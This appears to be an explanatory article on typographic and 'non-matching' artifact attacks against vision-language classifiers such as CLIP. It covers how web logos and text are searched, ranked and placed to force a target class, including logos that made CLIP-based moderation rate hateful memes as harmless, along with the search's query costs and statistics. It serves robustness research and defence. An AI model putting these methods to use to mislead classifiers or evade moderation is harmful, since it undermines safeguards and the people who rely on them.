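# Non-matching text and graphics that mislead vision-language classifiers: search, combination, transfer and defence

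## How vision-language classifiers decide, and why a pasted mark can change the answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images paired with text and can then match images to text or describe them in words. It is often used for zero-shot classification, in which the user writes a short description of each class and the model picks the class whose description best matches the image, with no training on that particular task. Such a classifier is easy to set up, but someone can change its answer by pasting a small word, logo or symbol onto the image, even when the mark has nothing to do with the correct class and does not name the wrong one.

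Researchers call such a mark an artifact, and the wrong class that the attacker wants is the target class. A team at OpenAI described the first version of the attack in 2021, using handwritten labels on everyday objects. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues searched web data for marks that work without naming the target, and tested them on CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA. These model designs date from 2021 to 2023, which is old for this field, but developers still widely use CLIP to encode images in larger systems, as Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues noted in *From What to How* (2025).

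### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence. A final projection in each encoder maps its vector into a shared space, where the picture and the sentence can be compared directly.

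CLIP was trained to predict which text belonged to which image in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each update moved the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. This objective allows the model to use any image feature that helps identify the caption, whether or not it comes from the objects in the picture. Most of the problems described below result from this.

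Classification reuses the matching skill:

1. The user turns each class name into a sentence. Radford and colleagues settled on "A photo of a {label}." as a default, which gained 1.3 points of accuracy over the bare label on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. The text encoder computes one vector per sentence. These vectors stay the same for every image, so the program stores them.
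3. The image encoder computes one vector for the image.
4. The program rescales all vectors to length 1 and multiplies the image vector with each text vector. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.
5. It multiplies each cosine by a scale factor. CLIP learned this number in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.
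6. A softmax function turns the scaled scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

In symbols, with $I(x)$ for the image vector, $T(c)$ for the text vector of class $c$, and $\alpha$ for the scale factor:

$$s_c = \alpha \cos\big(I(x), T(c)\big), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

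The softmax compares only the classes on the user's list, so it can't return "none of these" unless the user adds that as a class. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, not on how high they are. The large scale factor turns small differences between cosines into lopsided probabilities.

A mark needs only a small effect to change a classifier's answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier sorts faces into "senior" and "child" with a scale factor of 100.

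| | Score for "senior" | Score for "child" | Probability of "senior" | Probability of "child" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original face | 25 | 22 | 95% | 5% |
| Same face with a pasted mark | 24.5 | 26.5 | 12% | 88% |

With two classes, the softmax reduces to $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the lead of one score over the other. A lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The face's cosine similarity was originally 0.25 with "senior" and 0.22 with "child", so a shift of a few hundredths was enough to reverse the answer. The score for "senior" has hardly moved, because the face is still visible, but the mark has raised the score for "child". An operator who sees only the final 88% cannot tell that anything is wrong.

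### SigLIP and LLaVA

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept CLIP's two encoders but changed the training objective. CLIP's objective scores each caption for an image relative to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP's objective treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds a learned bias to the pair's scaled similarity and applies a sigmoid, which turns a single score into a probability. Most of this difference disappears at classification time. The usual practice, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, is still to apply a softmax over the scores of all the classes, and the bias cancels out because it is the same for every class.

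LLaVA is a large vision-language model (LVLM), in which a language model receives the output of an image encoder and answers in text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Haotian Liu and colleagues connected a CLIP image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A trainable projection converts the encoder's output into the format of word embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses for words. Vicuna then processes the converted image together with the user's question. To classify a face, the user asks which of the classes it belongs to.

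*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reviews LLaVA's two training stages. The first adjusted only the projection, and the second adjusted both the projection and the language model. Neither changed the CLIP image encoder, so LLaVA inherited whatever that encoder had learned about logos and stray words.

### Where the weakness comes from

A spurious correlation is an association that a model learns from its training data but that does not hold for the task. Many researchers call this a "shortcut", which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines as a feature that predicts the label in training but no longer does when conditions change in deployment. The best-documented case in models that learn from web captions is text in the picture.

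People who post a book cover or an advertisement tend to caption it with the words printed on it. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often this happens in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They ran text-recognition software over the images, found text in 54.6% of them, and compared it with the captions. Of all the words in the captions, 15% exactly matched words in the image, and 30% matched when the team allowed for small spelling differences, mainly to compensate for recognition errors. Lin and colleagues call a caption that repeats the visible text a parrot caption. Training on such captions rewards a model for matching the text in an image to the text in its caption, whatever else the image shows.

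They then checked whether CLIP depends on the text. Among images that contained text, the average cosine between image and caption was 0.336. Painting over the text with software lowered it to 0.297, while painting over comparable areas chosen at random lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words and not from damage to the picture. The net effect of the words is about 0.029, or 2.9 points at a scale factor of 100, almost exactly the lead that "senior" had in the invented example. This is a generous estimate of what a pasted mark can do, since many of these captions repeated the words that the software erased. On some images the score rose after the erasure, because the text had interfered with the match.

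The data and the models have also shaped each other. LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs that scored at least 0.28 with OpenAI's CLIP, which gives high scores to images with parrot captions. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, matches rendered words to their spelling more strongly than the original does, with an average similarity of 0.368 against 0.317. The filter cannot be the only cause of parrot captions, because Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a smaller collection filtered by rules rather than by CLIP, still has text in 37% of its images, and about 6% of its caption words appear exactly in the picture.

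All of this is correlation in existing models. Stronger evidence comes from models that Lin and colleagues trained on chosen subsets of three million pairs. The models trained only on images with text became the best at matching rendered words and among the worst at recognising things. With one of the two image encoders they tried, accuracy on ImageNet was 20.4% after training on a random sample and 7.1% after training on images with text. Captions that repeated the text in the image lowered accuracy more than the text itself did. Accuracy was 19.3%, close to the random sample, when every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it. It fell to 1.2% when every word of every caption appeared in the image.

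Reading text in an image can help a classifier recognise things such as stop signs and brands. In the same study, a different VLM that learned from images with text answered more questions correctly when the answer required reading a sign or a label (19.1% against 15.4%), and slightly fewer on ordinary pictures. But the same ability also operates on letters that have nothing to do with the question.

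#### The carton watermark

Text can also mislead a model that extracts no meaning from it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many ImageNet training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. The watermarks name carton factories or their contact people, so the link between watermark and class probably began with ordinary product photographs on the web. To test for this link, the team laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every image in ImageNet's validation set. The watermark repeated the word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with boxes, but it still misled models. The team concluded that the presence of the watermark matters more than its content.

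The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and its average probability for "carton" across all images rose by 7.6 percentage points. In *Mark My Words* (2023), Bykov, Müller and Höhne found a significant number of other ImageNet classes that respond to Chinese watermarks, across all the networks they studied.

The carton case is weak evidence that VLMs share the problem, though later papers, including one by Qraitem and colleagues, often cite it as proof. Under zero-shot classification, the watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on actual carton pictures by 12 to 16 points, which is only six to eight pictures because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. Averaged over all classes, it raised the probability of "carton" by only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points, so the watermark did disturb CLIP,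 but it did not generally make CLIP label other objects as cartons. CLIP seems to have learned the association (Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION), but not strongly enough to override what else is in the picture.

A correlation in the training data is not enough to make an attack, and the data alone cannot show which correlations a model should have ignored. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a theoretical result that two causal accounts can fit the same training data but differ on which feature is reliable. An intervention settles the question by changing the suspect feature while leaving the correct label the same, as when someone pastes a mark onto an image and reruns the classifier.

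### The first typographic attacks

Attacks that use text to mislead CLIP are almost as old as the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, observed that it was learning to read, and when it emerged that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed text-based attacks as a research direction. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) presented the results. It described units inside CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. If a word activates the same units as the object it names, adding the word to an image should make CLIP more likely to report that object. The team put incorrect handwritten labels on some common items and found that the classification often changed. In the best-known case, also reported by the news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod"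 note as an iPod. OpenAI's announcement named these "typographic attacks" and said they need "no more technology than pen and paper".

Handwriting does not scale, so the team automated the test. They printed the attack text eight times at fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, which changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted a success when the target class came out on top and had not done so before. The rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* vary a good deal with the word:

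| Text on the image | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

None of these four texts is the full name of its target class. "Shark" is a fragment of the name, "trash" is a related word, and a row of dollar signs is not a word. The 2021 article had already used what Qraitem and colleagues call non-matching text, although they present earlier attacks as limited to text that matches the target class exactly. Their description is fair for much of the work between the two papers. The 2021 article lacked a systematic way of finding such text. Some of its words came from looking through CLIP's internal units by hand, and others from trying every short ImageNet class name.

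The rates in the table also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that the team trained on CLIP's image vectors, not from zero-shot classification. Chelsea Voss, who ran these experiments, confirmed that the attack also works in the zero-shot setting, but the percentages may differ there. Dreyer and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors are more prone to spurious correlations than classification by text descriptions. Their analysis also suggests that the underlying weakness persists. In several versions of CLIP, including the larger ones, they found hundreds of internal components that influence predictions in unexpected ways, some tied to the look of printed text and others to quirks of the training data.

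### Text, graphics with text, and graphics without text

Qraitem and colleagues sort artifacts into three kinds. Non-matching text is plain text that does not spell the target class: a misspelling, a fragment, a word that sounds or looks similar, or a related word. For the class "Senior" their search turned up "senors" and "Retirement". A graphic with text is a logo or sign that contains words, such as a logo reading "Japan Cloud" for the class "Japan". A graphic without text has only shapes and colours to work with, and for "Japan" the effective ones included red-and-white designs that resemble the national flag. The following examples come from the same study:

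| Target class | Non-matching text | Graphic with text | Graphic without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | "J^P^N", "katsu" | "Japan Cloud" | red-and-white designs |
| Brown hair | "cRown" | brand names containing "Brown" | brown logos, animal symbols |
| Boeing | "BING" | "The Boring Company" | round or wing-like basketball team logos |

One clue to why "senors" or "BING" can affect a classifier comes from the 2021 work by Goh and colleagues. They rendered single words as images, ran them through CLIP's image encoder and looked for the words with the most similar results. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis", which only looks similar, and "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped. CLIP's image encoder therefore places a written word close both to words with similar meanings and to words with similar letters.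 A misspelling works through the similarity in letters, and a related word through the similarity in meaning.

Words in non-Latin scripts seem to work differently. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP linked such a word to its meaning, although the model does recognise the script and associates it with a region of the world. This fits the carton watermark, whose wording made little difference, and would explain why Japanese characters are among the effective graphics for "Japan" and Korean ones among those for "South Korea".

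The "non-matching" category is looser than its name implies. The search excluded text that explicitly matches a class name, but it kept "Japan Cloud", which contains the class name as a whole word. This graphic may affect the image encoder in the same way as a classic typographic attack. The Airbus logo, a graphic without text, is also closely tied to its class, "Airbus". The association between the company and its logo is correct, and the logo is misleading only because of where the attacker places it. In comparisons of the three kinds, some of the strength of graphics with text may come from text that names the class.

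The explanations for individual finds also deserve some caution, because people supplied them after the search had produced the marks. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that "Abacus" and "Arbys" work for "Airbus" because the model has learned to associate certain brand names or typographic styles with aircraft makers. Similar spelling looks like the simpler explanation, since both words share several letters with "Airbus", as do "ABUS" and "Areus", which the search found for the same class.

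### The attack stated formally, and what it requires

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model chooses for an image $x$, $y$ for the correct class, $a$ for an artifact, $c^*$ for the target class, and $x \oplus a$ for the image with the artifact pasted on. The definition that Qraitem and colleagues give of a successful attack amounts to two conditions:

$$F(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad F(x \oplus a) = c^*, \quad \text{where } c^* \neq y$$

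In words, the model must classify the clean image correctly and choose the target class once the mark is pasted on. The first condition excludes images the model already got wrong, since they can't show that the mark caused the error. The second requires the target class specifically, so a mark meant to turn "senior" into "child" fails if the answer becomes "teen". The mark therefore has to raise the target's score above that of every other class on the list, including the correct one.

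To find such a mark, the attacker only needs to query the model, that is, submit images and see the answers. Qraitem and colleagues rank artifacts by how often the model predicts the target class, so the attacker needs only the predicted labels, not their probabilities. The attacker does not need the model's weights, its training data or any understanding of how it works.

Adversarial noise, the better-known way of fooling an image classifier, usually requires much more. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the wrong class's score. They adjust every pixel slightly accordingly, and repeat both steps until the classifier's answer changes. The image still looks the same to a person. The method requires access to the model's internals, or to a similar substitute model, and the resulting pattern does not occur in nature. An artifact is visible, but it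 can be an ordinary logo or scrap of text of the kind common in web images.

The distinction between artifacts and adversarial noise is not perfectly sharp. Goh and colleagues point out that adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that an attacker optimises by computer, are visible and work on real objects. Some methods for computing noise also need only queries to the model, and Qraitem and colleagues cite one by Du and colleagues that is designed to use few queries. A firmer difference is that an optimiser builds adversarial noise to fit the network, whereas an artifact exploits something the network learned from its training data. The disadvantage for the attacker is that a failed artifact gives no direction for improvement, as a gradient would, so candidates have to come from somewhere else. Qraitem and colleagues took theirs from the same kind of web data from which the models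 learned their associations.

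## Finding artifacts by searching web data

An attacker who wants to paste the name of a wrong class onto an image can choose from the classifier's own list of class names. No such list exists for non-matching marks. There are almost 12 million five-letter strings, without counting symbols, fonts or logos. Most marks have very little effect. In *SLANT*, an earlier study of logos, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) pasted randomly chosen logos onto images in three tasks and found no significant change in performance.

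*Language-biased image classification* (2022) reports that CLIP relabelled some images even when the word pasted on them was not among the possible answers, and that some of the new labels were related to the word. It is hard to know which words outside the answer list will have this effect, so an attacker has to try them out. Anyone testing a classifier's defences has to do the same, because a test that uses only class names will miss any other words that mislead the classifier.

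To find misleading artifacts, Qraitem and colleagues (2025) collected graphics from the web, ranked them by how often each one made the classifier choose the target class, and then looked for the best position for the highest-ranked ones. They have also released their code.

### Collecting candidates

The graphics came from CC12M, the rule-filtered collection of captioned images. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (*Conceptual 12M*, 2021) built it from 12.4 million images on more than 100,000 web domains, each paired with its alt-text, the description that a website owner attaches to a picture. Companies often post their logos as separate image files, so a collection like this contains many logos and signs that fill the whole picture and are ready to paste.

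Qraitem and colleagues used CLIP to find artifacts in CC12M, a list of web addresses for millions of images. They ranked the images by similarity to a few general descriptions, such as "a photo of a graphic", and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 images. One per cent of the full collection would be about 124,000. The difference is probably due to dead links, since some of the images have disappeared since 2020.

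The team checked 1,000 of the retained images by hand and found that fewer than 2% were not graphics. At that rate, the 87,000 images include at most about 1,700 non-graphics, which do little harm because the ranking filters out useless candidates.

The check does not measure how many graphics the search missed. For CC12M, Changpinyo and colleagues kept only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels, with the longer side at most 2.5 times the shorter. Many logos on the web are smaller, wider or in other formats, so finding nothing in CC12M is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. The same procedure works on other collections, such as LAION.

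Text-recognition software then separated the graphics with text from those without. The words it read in the graphics became separate candidates, the plain-text artifacts that Qraitem and colleagues describe in their conference slides as "Text Scraped From Graphics". Misreadings may explain some of the odd spellings. "J^P^N", one of the finds for "Japan", looks like a misreading of a logo whose As have no crossbars.

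Finally, the team removed any text that exactly matched a class name in the task, to keep classic typographic attacks out of the results. The filter checks only the text as the software read it, so a logo read as "J^P^N" stays in the collection even if a person would read it as "JAPAN".

### Ranking by effect

For each target class, the team took images of the other classes, pasted the artifact onto each one at a random position and recorded the classifier's answers. To find marks for "frowning", for example, they pasted candidates onto smiling faces. An artifact's score is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation used above, with $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the images of other classes:

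$$P_{c^*}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i \oplus a) = c^*\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The team ranked the artifacts within each of the three kinds separately and kept the best of each, so the selection includes every kind, even if one is weaker.

This score is more lenient than the definition of a successful attack, because it also counts images that the model misclassified when they were clean. If a model already mistakes two out of ten smiling faces for frowning ones, a mark with no effect scores 0.2. This raises every candidate's score by roughly the same amount, so the ranking changes little, but the scores are too high to report as success rates. The team used other images and a stricter measure to calculate those rates.

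Random placement favours marks that work almost anywhere on an image. In SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues had instead pasted every logo in the top left corner, which takes the same number of queries but selects logos that work well there. However, random placement can give a good mark a low score if it lands in poor positions, and a mark that works in only one spot will probably be discarded before anyone tests it there.

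### What the search costs

Qraitem and colleagues used ten images per class for the search. In a two-class task, testing 87,000 artifacts once on each of the opposing class's ten images takes 870,000 queries. The table compares this with two ways of including position. It assumes nine possible positions, in a three-by-three grid, and 50 finalists, which is also the number of logos the team kept in SLANT.

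| Plan | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions only | 87,000 × 10 | 870,000 |
| All nine positions for every artifact | 87,000 × 10 × 9 | 7,830,000 |
| Random positions, then all nine for the top 50 | 870,000 + 50 × 10 × 9 | 874,500 |

Tuning the positions of the finalists adds only 4,500 queries, about half a per cent, and would add only 13,500 with 50 finalists of each kind. At one query per second, the third plan takes about ten days and the second about three months. An attacker with a copy of the model can run queries much faster, so the third plan's saving matters most against an online service that charges for queries or limits their rate.

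The number of queries grows with the number of classes, because every class contributes ten images. One of the team's five test tasks uses Country211, a dataset of photographs from 211 countries. With all 211 classes, each target has 2,100 opposing images, and one round of random placement takes about 183 million queries.

An attacker can use the same queries to rank artifacts for several countries. If a logo on a photograph from Chile makes the model predict "Japan", that prediction counts towards the logo's score for Japan, while a prediction of "Peru" would count towards its score for Peru. By storing the predictions, the attacker can rank all the artifacts for each of the 211 countries with 87,000 × 2,110 queries, less than 1% more than for one country.

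### How far to trust a score from ten images

An artifact tested on ten images can get only eleven scores, from 0 to 10. A score of 8 suggests a success rate of 80%, but the true rate on new images could be quite different. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual way of calculating error bars works badly on samples this small. For 8 out of 10, it gives a range that extends above 100%, and for 10 out of 10, it gives no uncertainty.

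They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ images, the Wilson interval is:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96, so a score of 8 out of 10 gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.94. The artifact might work on anywhere from about half of all images to nearly all of them.

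That interval applies to an artifact chosen before the test. The search does something riskier, because it tests 87,000 artifacts and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Suppose that every artifact had a true rate of 0.3. The chance that any one of them would score 8 or more out of 10 is

$$\binom{10}{8}0.3^8\,0.7^2 + \binom{10}{9}0.3^9\,0.7 + 0.3^{10} \approx 0.00159,$$

which sounds negligible, but over 87,000 artifacts it comes to about 138. The top 50 would have an average score of about 0.83, and on new images they would succeed only 30% of the time. The number of lucky artifacts could also be far from 138 in any one search, because all the artifacts face the same ten images. If those faces happen to be easy to misclassify, many artifacts look good at once.

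Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the observed performance of the best of many candidates is biased upwards, and that the usual measures of uncertainty are no longer valid for it.

Tuning the position inflates the score further, also by chance. If an artifact had a true rate of 0.3 at all nine positions, and the results were independent across positions, its best position would score about 5 out of 10 on average.

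#### What a separate test set corrects

Qraitem and colleagues measured their final success rates on images they had not used in the search. This removes selection bias from the reported rates, because an artifact that did well by chance on the ten search images has no advantage on new ones.

It cannot recover a better artifact that the search has already discarded. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two problems in randomised experiments: the gap between the winner's observed score and its true value, and the gap, called regret, between the truly best option and the one chosen.

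Suppose the search selects an artifact that scored 0.9 but has a true rate of 0.6, and rejects another with a true rate of 0.8. The test set will give a corrected estimate of about 0.6, but the selected artifact will still be 0.2 worse than the rejected one. This could easily happen, since an artifact with a true rate of 0.8 has a 32% chance of scoring below 8 out of 10. The loss may not matter much to an attacker, because an artifact that works 60% of the time is still useful, but a defender who wants to know the worst case would underestimate it.

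The test set is also less useful if the team uses it both to choose among the finalists and to report the winner's score. The team then needs a third set of images or a statistical correction, such as the one by Zrnic and Fithian, which extends to the top few winners. The search and test images also come from the same dataset, so a good result does not guarantee that the mark will work on a different kind of photograph.

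#### Why a small sample may still be enough

Qraitem and colleagues plotted the attack success rate against the number of images used to estimate an artifact's effect. The rate settled quickly for all three kinds of artifact, and they concluded that a small sample is enough. However, the curves are averages over all models and datasets, and an average over many artifacts settles much sooner than the score of any one of them. The curves are good evidence that ten images per class are enough to measure the attacks' overall strength, but weaker evidence that the top-ranked artifact is actually the strongest.

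The example with a true rate of 0.3 is also pessimistic. Since randomly chosen logos had little effect in SLANT, most of the 87,000 artifacts probably have much lower true rates. At a true rate of 0.1, the expected number that score 8 or more by luck falls from 138 to 0.03. Moderately effective artifacts are the most likely to be selected by luck. Ten images should therefore be enough to distinguish strong artifacts from useless ones, but often not enough to distinguish an artifact that works 80% of the time from one that works 60% of the time.

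A tester who needs a more reliable ranking can retest the best 1,000 artifacts on 100 new images each, which would add 100,000 queries to the original 870,000. An artifact with a true success rate of 0.3 would almost never succeed on 60 of those 100 images. Retesting also reduces regret, because an artifact that was moderately unlucky in the first round can still be among the 1,000.

### What the search found, and how "non-matching" it is

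The search produced effective artifacts of all three kinds. Some have an obvious connection to the target class, such as medical symbols for "Senior", the colours of the Brazilian flag for "Brazil", and moustaches and gender icons for "Man" and "Woman". Others are harder to explain, such as a Wi-Fi icon for "Airbus". Sorting the finds of Qraitem and colleagues by their relation to the class name shows how much the category covers:

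| Relation to the target class | Examples, with the target class in brackets |
|---|---|
| Contains the name or its main word | "Japan Cloud" (Japan), "Brown" (Brown hair) |
| Synonym or another form of the name | "Youth" (Teen), "KID" (Child), "Smile!" (Smiling) |
| Misspelling of the name | "senors" (Senior), "J^P^N" (Japan) |
| Related word with a different meaning | "K-POP" (South Korea), "Retirement" (Senior) |
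| Different word with similar letters | "BING" (Boeing), "Small" (Smiling) |
| Official symbol of the class | the Airbus logo (Airbus) |
| Loose visual resemblance at most | basketball team logos (Boeing), the Wi-Fi icon (Airbus) |

The first two rows are close to classic typographic attacks. The filter let through "Youth" for "Teen" and "Smile!" for "Smiling", although a person would say both name the class. The result also depends on the class names the user chooses. If the user renamed "Child" to "Kid", the filter would remove "KID", even though the images and the mark had not changed.

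Marks that nearly match a class name still cause real errors. Adding the word for an older person to a smiling face does not make the face older, and a defender who blocks only exact class names will not stop "Youth". But near-matches are weaker evidence that unrelated marks can control a classifier. Qraitem and colleagues report success rates by kind of artifact, not by closeness to the class name, so it is unclear how much of the overall success comes from near-matches.

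A stricter filter would help, but no simple rule removes every word related to the class name and keeps every unrelated one. One option is to filter by edit distance, the number of single-character additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into another. Removing everything within two edits of the class name would catch "Senors", "BING" and "J^P^N", which are each two edits away, but miss "Smile" and "KID", which are three. No spelling rule would catch "Youth". The two-edit filter would also remove unrelated words when the class name is short, such as "mug" for "Man". A tester could add a list of synonyms to the filter, or sort the finalists by hand into groups like those in the table and report a separate rate for each group.

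In the earlier study, SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues had one team member go through the top 50 logos and remove any that depicted the class, such as a logo of a traffic light for the class "traffic light". This took less than two minutes per task. The 2025 study does not describe such a step, and its finds for "Airbus" include the Airbus logo.

#### Logos that models treat as words

A further problem with the Airbus logo is that a graphic without text may work much like a written name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested four LVLMs on logos that contained no words. OpenAI's o3 reported text in about 53% of the logos, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%, Qwen3-VL in 56% and LLaVA-1.6 in 66%. Given only the golden arches, for example, models answered "McDonald's" and often stated that the word was visible. Telling them to extract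 only text they could read did not solve the problem.

If a model treats the Airbus logo as the word "Airbus", pasting the logo is a typographic attack that no text filter can detect. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiment tested models that answer in text. In LLaVA, the team traced the errors to the projection between the image encoder and the language model, a component CLIP does not have. In CLIP, the cause may instead be the units that Goh and colleagues found in 2021, which respond to a concept in both pictures and written words.

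#### Marks with no clear connection to the class

The clearest cases of unrelated marks come from SLANT, in which Qraitem and colleagues searched for logos that made CLIP-based moderation systems classify hateful memes as harmless. The logos they found, including Motorola's, had no apparent connection to harmlessness but still made the systems less accurate. In another task, the Adidas logo made a model more likely to describe a person as greedy.

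A list of synonyms or misspellings would not have produced these marks. They have no apparent connection to the class, but a model may have learned associations from web captions that people would not think of. "Harmless" is also a broad class with no typical appearance, so it is harder to say what counts as a match for it than for "Airbus".

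## Other ways to search, and what each costs

Exhaustive ranking, which pastes every candidate mark and counts the results, uses most of its queries on marks that have no effect. A tester can save queries by guessing which marks are worth pasting. Researchers have based such guesses on a classifier's gradients, the similarity between words and images, and suggestions from language models. Each shortcut either requires more access to the classifier or leaves some effective marks untried.

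### Ranking every logo in one corner

In the logo study SLANT, Qraitem and colleagues tested every logo in a set of about 87,000, and their only shortcut was to place each one in the top left corner. Using one position keeps differences in placement from affecting the scores, but the ranking misses any logo that works only elsewhere in the image.

When the team checked the top 50 by hand, they kept some logos that were loosely related to the target. For "traffic light", they kept logos in the colours of a traffic signal, and for "iPod" the Apple logo appeared repeatedly. A stricter reviewer might have removed the Apple logo, since Apple makes the iPod, so two people doing the check could produce different lists.

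SLANT's most useful result for a tester is that randomly chosen logos, its control, had little effect in any of the three tasks (spotting hateful memes, classifying ImageNet photographs and choosing adjectives for faces). Random logos cover part of the picture and look out of place just as the attacker's logos do, so the damage depends on which logo the attacker uses rather than on the covering or the oddity.

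The control also shows that a quick check with a few random logos measures the effect of a typical logo but reveals little about how many logos in the bank are harmful. If 100 of the 87,000 logos were highly effective, a random sample of 50 would usually contain none of them.

### Using gradients to narrow the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, let an optimiser find out what fools the classifier and then looked for real pictures with a similar effect. They called the method SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is the vector that a network computes for an input. To turn images of a source class into a target class, SNAFUE works as follows:

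1. An image generator produces 30 synthetic patches. Using the classifier's gradients, the program adjusts the generator until each patch, pasted anywhere on a source image, pushes the answer towards the target. A second classifier penalises patches that look like the target itself. The program keeps the 10 most effective.
2. The program runs 265,457 natural images through the classifier and records the internal features just before the output layer. It does the same for the 10 patches.
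3. It keeps the 300 natural images whose features are closest to those of any patch, measured by cosine similarity. It excludes images for which the classifier already ranks the target among its top ten classes.
4. It pastes these 300 at random positions on 50 source images and keeps the 10 that raise the target's probability most.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to the features that the synthetic patches have in common. If feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across the 10 patches, its weight is

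$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right).$$

A feature that is equally strong in all 10 patches gets a weight of 1, and one that varies by more than its own average gets 0. Patches that fool the classifier more often also count for more.

Training the patches takes most of the computation. Casper and colleagues used 64 batches of 32 pasted images, which comes to 61,440 pasted images if they used that many for each of the 30 patches. Step 4 adds 15,000. Pasting all 265,457 natural images onto 50 source images would produce 13.3 million. The features of the natural images can be computed once and reused for every target. The team also found that 4 synthetic patches worked about as well as 64.

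#### What SNAFUE found

The team tested SNAFUE on ResNet18, a small network trained on ImageNet, rather than on a VLM. For each of the 1,000 classes, they attacked the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which produced 50,000 natural patches. Of these, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source images, after subtracting the images that the network already assigned to the target without a patch. The team seems to have selected and scored the patches on the same 50 images per class, so the winner's curse may have raised this figure a little.

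As a control, the team cut patches from the centre of target-class pictures and screened them in the same way. These reached the 50% mark more often, in 10.4% of cases, so someone who only wants to change the answer may do better to paste in a piece of a target-class picture, as a typographic attacker pastes in the target's name. SNAFUE is more useful for finding associations that few people would guess. A picture of a cat on an envelope made the network answer "carton", probably because many training photographs show cats in boxes. Red and orange cars pushed it towards "fiddler crab".

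SNAFUE mostly failed between dissimilar classes. The team tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the images, although each patch covered about 15% of the picture. The synthetic patches usually succeeded that often, so the network was open to attack. Either the collection contained no natural image with the same effect, or SNAFUE did not find one.

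This result is weak evidence about how well logos would mislead a VLM, because ResNet18 learned from labelled photographs rather than web captions, and SNAFUE's candidates were mainly ordinary photographs and textures. The "harmless" logos in SLANT misled CLIP-based systems even though they had no obvious link to their class.

Some of SNAFUE's other failures would also occur in a search for logos. Pictures of African elephants got past the filter and made the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, much as "Youth" got past the text filter for "Teen". The synthetic patches also tended to resemble one another, so they could all lead to the same weakness and leave others undiscovered. In some cases the chosen images shared several features, such as brown fur and green grass, and it was unclear which one misled the classifier.

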